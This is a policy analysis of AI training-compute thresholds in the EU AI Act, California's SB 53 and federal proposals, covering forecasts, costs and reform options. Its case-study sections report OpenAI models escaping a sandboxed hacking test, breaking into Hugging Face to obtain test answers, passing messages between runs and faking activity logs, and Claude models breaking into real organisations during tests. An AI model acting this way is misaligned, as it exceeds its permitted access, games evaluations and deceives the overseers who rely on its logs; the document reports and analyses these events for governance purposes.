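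Grok-3 had passed the 10^26 threshold seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer published after the signing, is wrong to state that no current model meets it. The explainer also says the threshold is "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs", but Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was short of it by a factor of less than three. Its estimate that five to eight companies currently fall under the law is hard to reconcile with its claim that no model meets the threshold, since SB 53 covers only companies that have trained a model above 10^26 or started to.

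### Newer flagships that used less compute

A company's newest model does not always take the most compute to train. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. If it had done so again, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the training that follows pre-training. By Epoch's rough estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, about the same as the 3.6 × 10^25 for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

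Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's estimated total is about 6 × 10^25. So when Newsom signed SB 53 that month, most leading models of the previous two and a half years would have been below its threshold. Epoch considered this a temporary lull and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

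In March 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used far fewer operations than that, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models.

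According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the statement's figure covers total training compute, including reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes compute used to generate private training data, which the EU counts and California may or may not.

Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said leading models were trained with about 10^27 operations while criticising a proposed American threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his figure but gives no source for it. The figure is twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 and ten times the upper limit McCandlish gave for most of this year's Claude models.

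Both statements can be true because they describe different sets of models. McCandlish was describing most of Anthropic's releases, so a few could be much larger, and said that the company does not know its competitors' figures. Sacks may have meant the largest models in the industry. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10^26, and used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable. That figure is a guess, and Nesov's earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series now looks several times too high for at least some of those models.

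However, 10^27 operations cannot be typical of frontier models if several Claude models reached the frontier with less than a tenth of that compute.

Outsiders can easily overestimate the size of a training run if they start from a company's total computing power. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI. At Heim and Koessler's price, that would pay for about 140 runs of 10^26 operations. But companies also use their chips to serve customers and try out ideas. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, which do not count towards any model's total. Anthropic's spending also makes it unlikely that a lack of money kept its models below 10^26.

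McCandlish's statement is first-hand and is the best evidence available about any large developer's compute in 2026. Anthropic had reasons to publish it, since it has argued for a threshold of 10^25 since June and a low figure makes its training look efficient. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it would cover more Claude models. That also implies that some Claude models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU rules already apply.

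### What forecasters expected

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted how many models would pass each threshold. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing, assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models, then estimated how many models would come close to the largest. The table gives the middle forecasts, with ranges in brackets.

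| Threshold and date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | | 33 by the middle of the year |
| 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | | No count |
| 10^26, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | About 10 | Two to four models with estimates near or above it |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) | No count; most of the year's Claude models below it |

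The forecast for 10^25 has held up reasonably well so far. The count rose from 24 to 33 in the first half of 2025, and at that pace it would have reached about 42 by the end of the year, close to the middle forecast. The same pace through December 2026 would give just under 60, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. At 2024's slightly faster rate, the total would be in the mid-60s.

The forecasts for 10^26 look too high. Public estimates for 2025 put Grok-3 and Grok 4 above that threshold, and less certainly Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5. Other models may also have passed it, since Epoch had no figure for several, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both forecasts assumed that developers would keep making their models larger, and in 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, mostly stayed below 10^26. The 40% share of compute that Kumar and Manning allotted to training may also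 have been too high, given how much of OpenAI's compute went to experiments. Their lower bound of 12 models by the end of 2026 could still be right if other companies trained larger models than Anthropic did.

### What it costs to reach each threshold

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the computing alone would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Later figures suggest that real runs cost somewhat more. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, or $100 million for each 10^26 operations.

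If a dollar has kept buying twice as much computing every 2.1 years, reaching either threshold costs roughly half as much in late 2026 as it did in 2024. On Heim and Koessler's figures, that would be about $3.5 million for 10^25 and $35 million for 10^26. The actual price depends on the rental market, and a chip shortage can keep it high for a time.

A well-funded start-up could afford either amount. Some publicly funded research projects could now afford to reach the European threshold too, although they would also need staff, data and earlier experiments. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, so the gap between the cost of reaching the thresholds and the cost of training the biggest models widens each year.

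### Does 10^25 cover too many models?

The European threshold covers more models than necessary. When the EU chose it, four models had reached it, all near the top of the field. Today the total is probably above 50, and the largest training run known to Epoch used 50 times the threshold. Erben and colleagues thought compute should be used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Mistral Large, which Epoch estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, was a strong model in early 2024, but a new model of the same ability would not be among the leaders today. Its provider would still have to notify the Commission and either meet the duties of Article 55 or try to rebut the presumption.

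The Commission's workload has grown less than the count suggests, because the Commission deals with companies, and a company can reuse much of its testing and security work across several models. The 33 models in the mid-2025 count came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Older models also drop out of use but stay in Epoch's total.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be a mistake on present evidence. It would remove the presumption from most of this year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one. A smaller increase, to 2 or 3 × 10^25, would remove the presumption from many of the early models. Of the 25 models for which Epoch has an estimate, 13 are below 3 × 10^25. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how far below 10^26 its frontier models are, so the Commission would need the companies'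 figures before choosing a new threshold.

### Does 10^26 cover too few?

California's threshold covers too few models. The Legislature meant it to cover the most advanced ones, and Anthropic has now said that some of those took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If one of the smaller Claude models deceived Anthropic to escape its controls, SB 53 would not require the company to tell the state, however capable the model was.

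Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above 10^26, and it has published a framework under SB 53. A competitor that matched its efficiency but kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said the Hugging Face attack escaped regulation because the rules rely on the 10^26 threshold. That is harder to establish, because the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic does not have OpenAI's compute figures. Even if the models had used far more than 10^26 operations in training, the attack might not have met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

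## Does training compute still show which models are dangerous?

Training compute still helps identify the companies that build the most advanced models, but it is a poor guide to which of those models are dangerous. Developers get much more capability from each operation than they did in 2023, and some of that capability comes from computation that none of the three rules counts. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked another company, and California's SB 53 did not require a report. The compute threshold may not have been a reason for this, because the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident was probably enough to exclude the attack.

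### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

The best-known critique is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher. Hooker wrote, in a passage that Ansari quotes, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

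Compute thresholds rest on the assumptions that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Hooker doubts both. Compute predicts capability well only while training methods stay the same, and developers keep changing them. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than the older GPT-4.5. A threshold based on the models of 2023 therefore reflects that year's training methods.

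The link between capability and harm is looser still, because harm also depends on who uses a model, what it can connect to and how well its targets defend themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 140,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. A configuration error mattered more in these cases than unusual ability. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the test environment had an internet connection by mistake, that the models used "very basic techniques" and that one of them was not a frontier model (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

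OpenAI's own ratings also suggest that a model's size is a weak guide to how dangerous it is. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. The cheaper models probably took less compute to train, though OpenAI may have built them partly from the larger one. "High" is a broad category, so Luna may be worse at hacking than Sol, but OpenAI still thought the cheapest model in the family needed strong safeguards.

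### Is a rough first filter good enough?

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and that better algorithms weaken the link between a fixed threshold and a level of risk. But they say Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about the purpose of thresholds. They say a first filter has to be easy to apply, available early and roughly right, because a closer examination follows. They also expected the link to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond.

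Training compute still has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, after deciding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. That judgement is a much better indicator of danger than a count of operations, but OpenAI could reach it only once it had a model to examine.

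The reply therefore answers much of Hooker's case, since a measure can predict harm badly and still identify the models that deserve a closer look. Harmless models above the threshold do not refute the reply. It would fail if some of the most capable models regularly fell below the threshold, because nobody would then have to examine them. It would also fail if another measure, just as easy to measure and available as early, identified the models that deserve a closer look more accurately.

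Evidence of missed models now exists. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations counts heavily against California's number. The European threshold has missed at least one strong model too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

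6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training R1's base model took a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, not counting the later training that turned it into R1. One such model does not make the threshold useless as a first filter, especially in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model below it. The filter would have little value if leading models were often trained with that little compute.

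### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose that it triples every year. A developer then needs a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. For a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the requirement three years later is:

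10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

This is below both the European and Californian thresholds. At the same rate, the requirement would have fallen to 10^25 around December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect.

Tripling each year is close to what researchers have measured. In a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, Epoch AI and its co-authors found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their uncertainty range for the halving time was roughly five to 14 months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slow end of that range and about 150 at the fast end.

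| Assumed rate of progress | Gain over three years | Compute in 2026 that matches 10^26 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Compute needed halves every 8 months (central estimate) | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Halves every 14 months (slow end) | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Halves every 5 months (fast end) | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

Even at the slow end of the study's range, a developer could now match the performance the White House had in mind with about a sixth of the compute. Its data end in 2023, so the rate may be different now. The study also measured how well models predict text, and their skill at hacking or biology may have improved at a different pace.

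The calculation does not show that every model above 4 × 10^24 operations is dangerous. No model had used 10^26 operations in 2023, so the White House did not know what such a model could do. Leading developers also use much of the efficiency gain to build better models rather than to train equivalent ones with less compute. The threshold loses the most coverage among companies a year or two behind them, which can match earlier frontier models while staying below it.

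### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In 2024, later training added at most about 14% to the compute used in pre-training for the large models that Heim and Koessler knew of. But in July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If the two stages used equal compute, counting only pre-training would have missed half of the roughly 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for the model.

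SB 53 and the EU rules both count reinforcement learning, so developers cannot avoid the rules by moving compute between training stages. But the total has become harder to interpret, because the scaling laws that justified compute thresholds describe pre-training. Heim and Koessler pointed out that these laws provide no basis for treating an operation in later training as equivalent to one in pre-training. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

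Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can score automatically, such as writing code, and skill at coding carries over to hacking. Guru told the Assembly hearing that Anthropic's models had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests two years earlier. In 2025 they began to beat people in hacking competitions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Guru linked this progress partly to better coding. Two models with the same total compute could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on what their developers trained them to do.

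### Computation when a model runs

A finished model can also do better by working longer on a problem, for example by writing out more reasoning or by trying many solutions and keeping the best one. None of the three rules counts this computation. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it does more work at run time. A reduction of that size would put the model well below both thresholds in force.

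In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports performance as a curve over different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. Training compute is the same at every point on the curve, so the model's capability depends partly on how much reasoning its user is willing to pay for.

Adding run-time computation to the training total would not solve this, because the run-time amount is far smaller. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens, or roughly one part in 47 million of its training compute. A user could have the model write a thousand times as many tokens without noticeably changing the total.

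Companies have a practical reason to use less of their computing for larger pre-training runs. Transformer reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for serving its users. Serving users took 44% of its computing, by one estimate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August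 hearing, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

At the hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay blamed a combination of three conditions. The models had improvised a way to pass messages between separate test runs, the prototype was unusually persistent, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. Only the prototype's persistence was a property of a model, and training compute would not have revealed it. This supports Hooker's view that the circumstances in which a company uses a model matter as much as the model's size.

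### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Officials have not said clearly which part of the law excluded the attack. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing only that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as compute, spending, death or injury to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. Her list does not match SB 53, which has a revenue test but no spending test. Under the law, an incident in which a model deceives its developer can also be reportable without deaths or damage. The Assembly's background paper omits that kind of incident too.

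The table applies the statute's conditions to what is publicly known.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | No public figure for either model | Unknown |
| Death, injury or catastrophic harm, required for three of the four kinds of incident | None reported | No |
| For the fourth kind: the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Probably |
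| The deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking skill | Probably |
| The deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | One company hacked, nobody hurt, limited financial loss | Doubtful |

SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Arnold and Llerena, the exclusion arguably does not cover a test of hacking skill that was not expected to lead to a real attack.

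They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the attack fell far short of the mass injury or damage the law describes. OpenAI's critics could answer that SB 53 names a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe. A court might agree with them, although the Office evidently did not.

The definition of an incident is therefore the better-supported explanation. A statement from a spokesperson for the Office also supports it: the spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The compute threshold would be a second reason if training each model took fewer than 10^26 operations, but no public evidence establishes whether it did.

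OpenAI had already published a framework to comply with SB 53, so compute as a first filter had not missed the company. The duty to report was too narrow to produce the information the state needed. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena, so their laws have the same weakness.

California instead depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. The company noticed irregular activity in May, but it gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate for only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, and Snow did not answer directly.

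### What Wiener, OpenAI and Newsom's office said

State senator Scott Wiener told KQED soon after the attack that SB 53 was still a strong law but that the work was not finished. By September, he was telling Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it had several "pathways to trigger the bill".

Wiener is right that SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. It would have required a report when a model acted autonomously without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so if OpenAI's models fell below it, the earlier bill would not have covered them either.

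OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and fought SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web describes it as the first major AI company to ask for a stronger version of the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

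That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a case where a model escaped from its test and stayed inside OpenAI's own network, even though such an escape could be an early warning of a worse one. None of the changes that The Next Web lists would alter the compute threshold, so a developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would still have no duties.

Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, defended his record. She told Mission Local that it had ignored his signing of SB 53 in its questions, and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The office did not say that the law had worked in this case. In November, Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting.

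### Would a threshold of 10^25 have covered the models?

A threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI's GPT-4 appears to have passed that level in 2023. The prototype was more capable than Sol, so it had probably passed 10^25 too.

Lowering California's threshold would not by itself have made the attack reportable, because the definition of an incident would have stayed the same. A lower threshold might matter more for cases like Anthropic's. Guru mentioned the company's non-frontier model when asking whether California and Europe should lower their thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models. The July 2025 version of the bill would have covered a large developer's smaller models too.

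Europe's duty to report serious incidents also depends on a definition. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in to steal test answers does not clearly qualify. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, fits the case better because it expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so under the Code's five-day deadline its report was due by 26 July at the latest. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU, but the date is not public. The Commission could not have fined the company for a late report before 2 August, when its power to do so began.

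Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to laboratory tests. That argument is stronger for the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card for Sol's launch is dated 9 July, the same day as the first of the hacking actions that Hugging Face counted.

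## Who can move the line, and what could replace it?

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. In California, only the Legislature can change it. Executive Order 14110 let the Secretary of Commerce redefine the federal threshold or replace compute with another measure, but that power ended with the order. The federal rule was the easiest of the three to update, but also the easiest to revoke. The need for legislation has kept SB 53 in force, though it also makes the law slow to correct.

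| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Procedure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Consult four other senior officials | Commerce proposed keeping 10^26 in 2024; the power ended in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | Still 10^25 |
| SB 53 | California Legislature | New law, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | First advice due 1 January 2027 |
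| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, approved by a board | Never became law |

California has twice considered a faster procedure. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The July 2025 version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but the final law does not. Companies therefore have a threshold that no official can change on short notice, but the state has no quick way to respond when it goes out of date.

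### How a delegated act works

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

The Commission drafts the act and consults experts named by the member states. It then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. A majority of Parliament's members, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, can block the act, but neither institution can rewrite it. An act adopted in early December 2026 could take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if Parliament or the Council extended the period.

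### Should the EU raise 10^25?

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), written for the news service MLex, reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The article calls 10^25 outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023, and says tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models that had already passed it by mid-2025.

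Bertuzzi presents the issue as a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. The timing may also have discouraged a change. The Commission was four months from gaining the power to fine companies, and Parliament and the Council had not finished the Digital Omnibus. A new threshold would have changed which companies had to comply with Article 55 just as enforcement began. No later decision to change the threshold appears to be public.

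Article 51 mentions two reasons for amending the threshold, and they point in opposite directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^25 with models that are nowhere near the best, which is an argument for a higher threshold. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports an increase, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But given Anthropic's disclosure, a large increase looks likely to exclude some frontier models.

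The Commission can judge a smaller increase in the threshold better than anyone else, because providers must send it their compute estimates and it can demand their test results. It could look at what models trained with 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations can do, and raise the threshold only if none of them is nearly as capable as the leading models.

Until the threshold changes, providers of older or weaker models can try to rebut the presumption, but each case takes work for both the provider and the regulator, and the number of cases grows with the number of models.

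### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review three definitions each year and to tell the Legislature whether to update them. The definition of a frontier model should cover models at the frontier of AI development, that of a frontier developer should cover companies which are themselves at the frontier, and that of a large frontier developer should cover those with ample resources. The California Department of Technology must take five things into account:

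- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them;
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

Compute meets the third criterion well and the fifth poorly. None of the five criteria covers how closely a measure corresponds to danger, although the department must also assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes.

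The first criterion could matter most. If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. No such federal definition exists now. Executive Order 14409 has the NSA decide which models are covered, using classified tests that California could not easily copy. If Congress passed a law setting a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure.

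The department stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its new models had needed. The department can still use both, because its duty to consider recent evidence does not depend on the comments.

The first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the official listing, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed, and the department does not appear to have published its recommendations since. If it recommends a lower threshold, the Legislature would still have to pass a bill, and a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. The review covers only the three definitions of who must comply, not the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition is the more likely reason that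 SB 53 did not require a report of the attack.

### The November 2026 recommendations

Governor Newsom's administration has proposed a larger change. In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state's Government Operations Agency recommends that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each large developer to write its own. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

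The Governor of California lists the main recommendations without giving a compute figure, whether 10^26 or a replacement. If "all" is meant literally, the baseline standards would apply even to companies that have never trained a model near that size. That would meet Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models. It would also cover thousands of companies that SB 53 was written to leave out, so the standards would have to be very light or vary with the size of the company or model.

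Other recommendations would still need a way to select models. The announcement refers to independent oversight of "powerful" models, which no one could enforce without defining "powerful".

The agency also wants power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Training compute is a poor trigger for such a cap because a company could automate its research with a fairly small model, and the amount of compute used to train that model would not show how the company was using it. A rule on self-improvement would more naturally apply to an activity, such as letting AI run training experiments unsupervised. The agency's proposals are recommendations to lawmakers, and SB 53's definitions stay as they are until the Legislature acts.

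### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In Washington, the debate is about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic (2026) proposed it in June, together with a test of company size, in a framework written mainly for the federal government. A developer would have duties only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the criteria would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

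A draft bill followed, which *Politico* published on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text that never mentions Anthropic and leaves some of the penalties blank. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the June framework, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

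The June framework and the draft bill treat start-ups differently. The framework exempts any company that does not meet its size test. The draft bill has two tiers, as SB 53 does, and defines a frontier developer as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations. Rijo also reports a $500 million revenue test, which is not part of that definition and presumably decides who belongs in the upper tier.

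David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked the bill on 17 October. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he added that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, EconoTimes reports.

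The objection fails against the June framework. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that spends $300 million a year on research would have no duties under the framework, even if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 already requires such a company to publish a transparency report and to report critical safety incidents. The framework would therefore be more lenient on small companies than California's current law, even though the framework's compute threshold is lower.

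The objection applies better to the draft bill. If the cost of renting enough computing for 10^25 operations keeps falling at the rate assumed earlier, it will drop from about $3.5 million now to less than $1 million by early 2031. Many start-ups could then be frontier developers under the bill, so Sacks is right to say "eventually". "Sweep in" is harder to judge, because the burden depends on what the bill would require of the lower tier. If those developers only had to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, as in SB 53, the burden would be small, but if they had to pay for outside evaluations, those could cost more than training the model.

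Congress could remove the problem by applying the June framework's size test to the whole bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. But the backlash came from safety advocates who thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers models above 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill sets a threshold a tenth as high, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because the two bills impose different duties.

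Trahan released an updated version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as setting a federal floor for AI legislation and adding recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks it covers. Neither bill had become law by early December.

### What else could a threshold measure?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of building a model, the model itself, or its impact once people use it. It counts training compute as a measure of cost. The report advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure a threshold uses, as well as for changing the number.

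The table compares the main candidates on four practical tests.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to avoid? | Close to risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, to within about 30% | Hardly | Fairly, though efficient methods lower the total | Loosely |
| Training cost | Roughly | Hardly | Less so, unless the law fixes the price | Loosely, and less each year |
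| Capability in tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Depends on who runs the tests | Most closely |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, for listed companies | Yes | Poorly |
| Company spending on AI | Yes | Partly | Fairly | Loosely |
| Number of users | No | Partly | Not for open models | Only for some harms |

**Capability** comes closest to what regulators care about, and Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is above the threshold. If the law applied only to models that had shown a dangerous ability, a company could avoid it by not testing, so the law would still need a first filter, such as compute, to decide who must run the tests.

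The result also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models score differently at different levels of reasoning effort, so a law would have to specify what level to use. A government laboratory could run the tests itself, as Executive Order 14409 allows for tests of hacking ability, but only on models that companies hand over.

**Training cost** looks like compute expressed in dollars, but the two drift apart. A fixed sum buys more operations every year, and each operation achieves more. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years a developer can get about 70 times as much out of the same budget:

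2^(3 ÷ 2.1) × 3^3 ≈ 2.7 × 27 ≈ 73

A developer just under a fixed compute threshold gains only the factor of 27. A cost threshold therefore protects companies with small budgets better, but tracks their models' capabilities less closely. Cost is also easier to manipulate, because a cloud company that owns part of an AI laboratory can sell it computing at a discount. SB 1047 avoided this by using average market prices, according to the text in AGORA.

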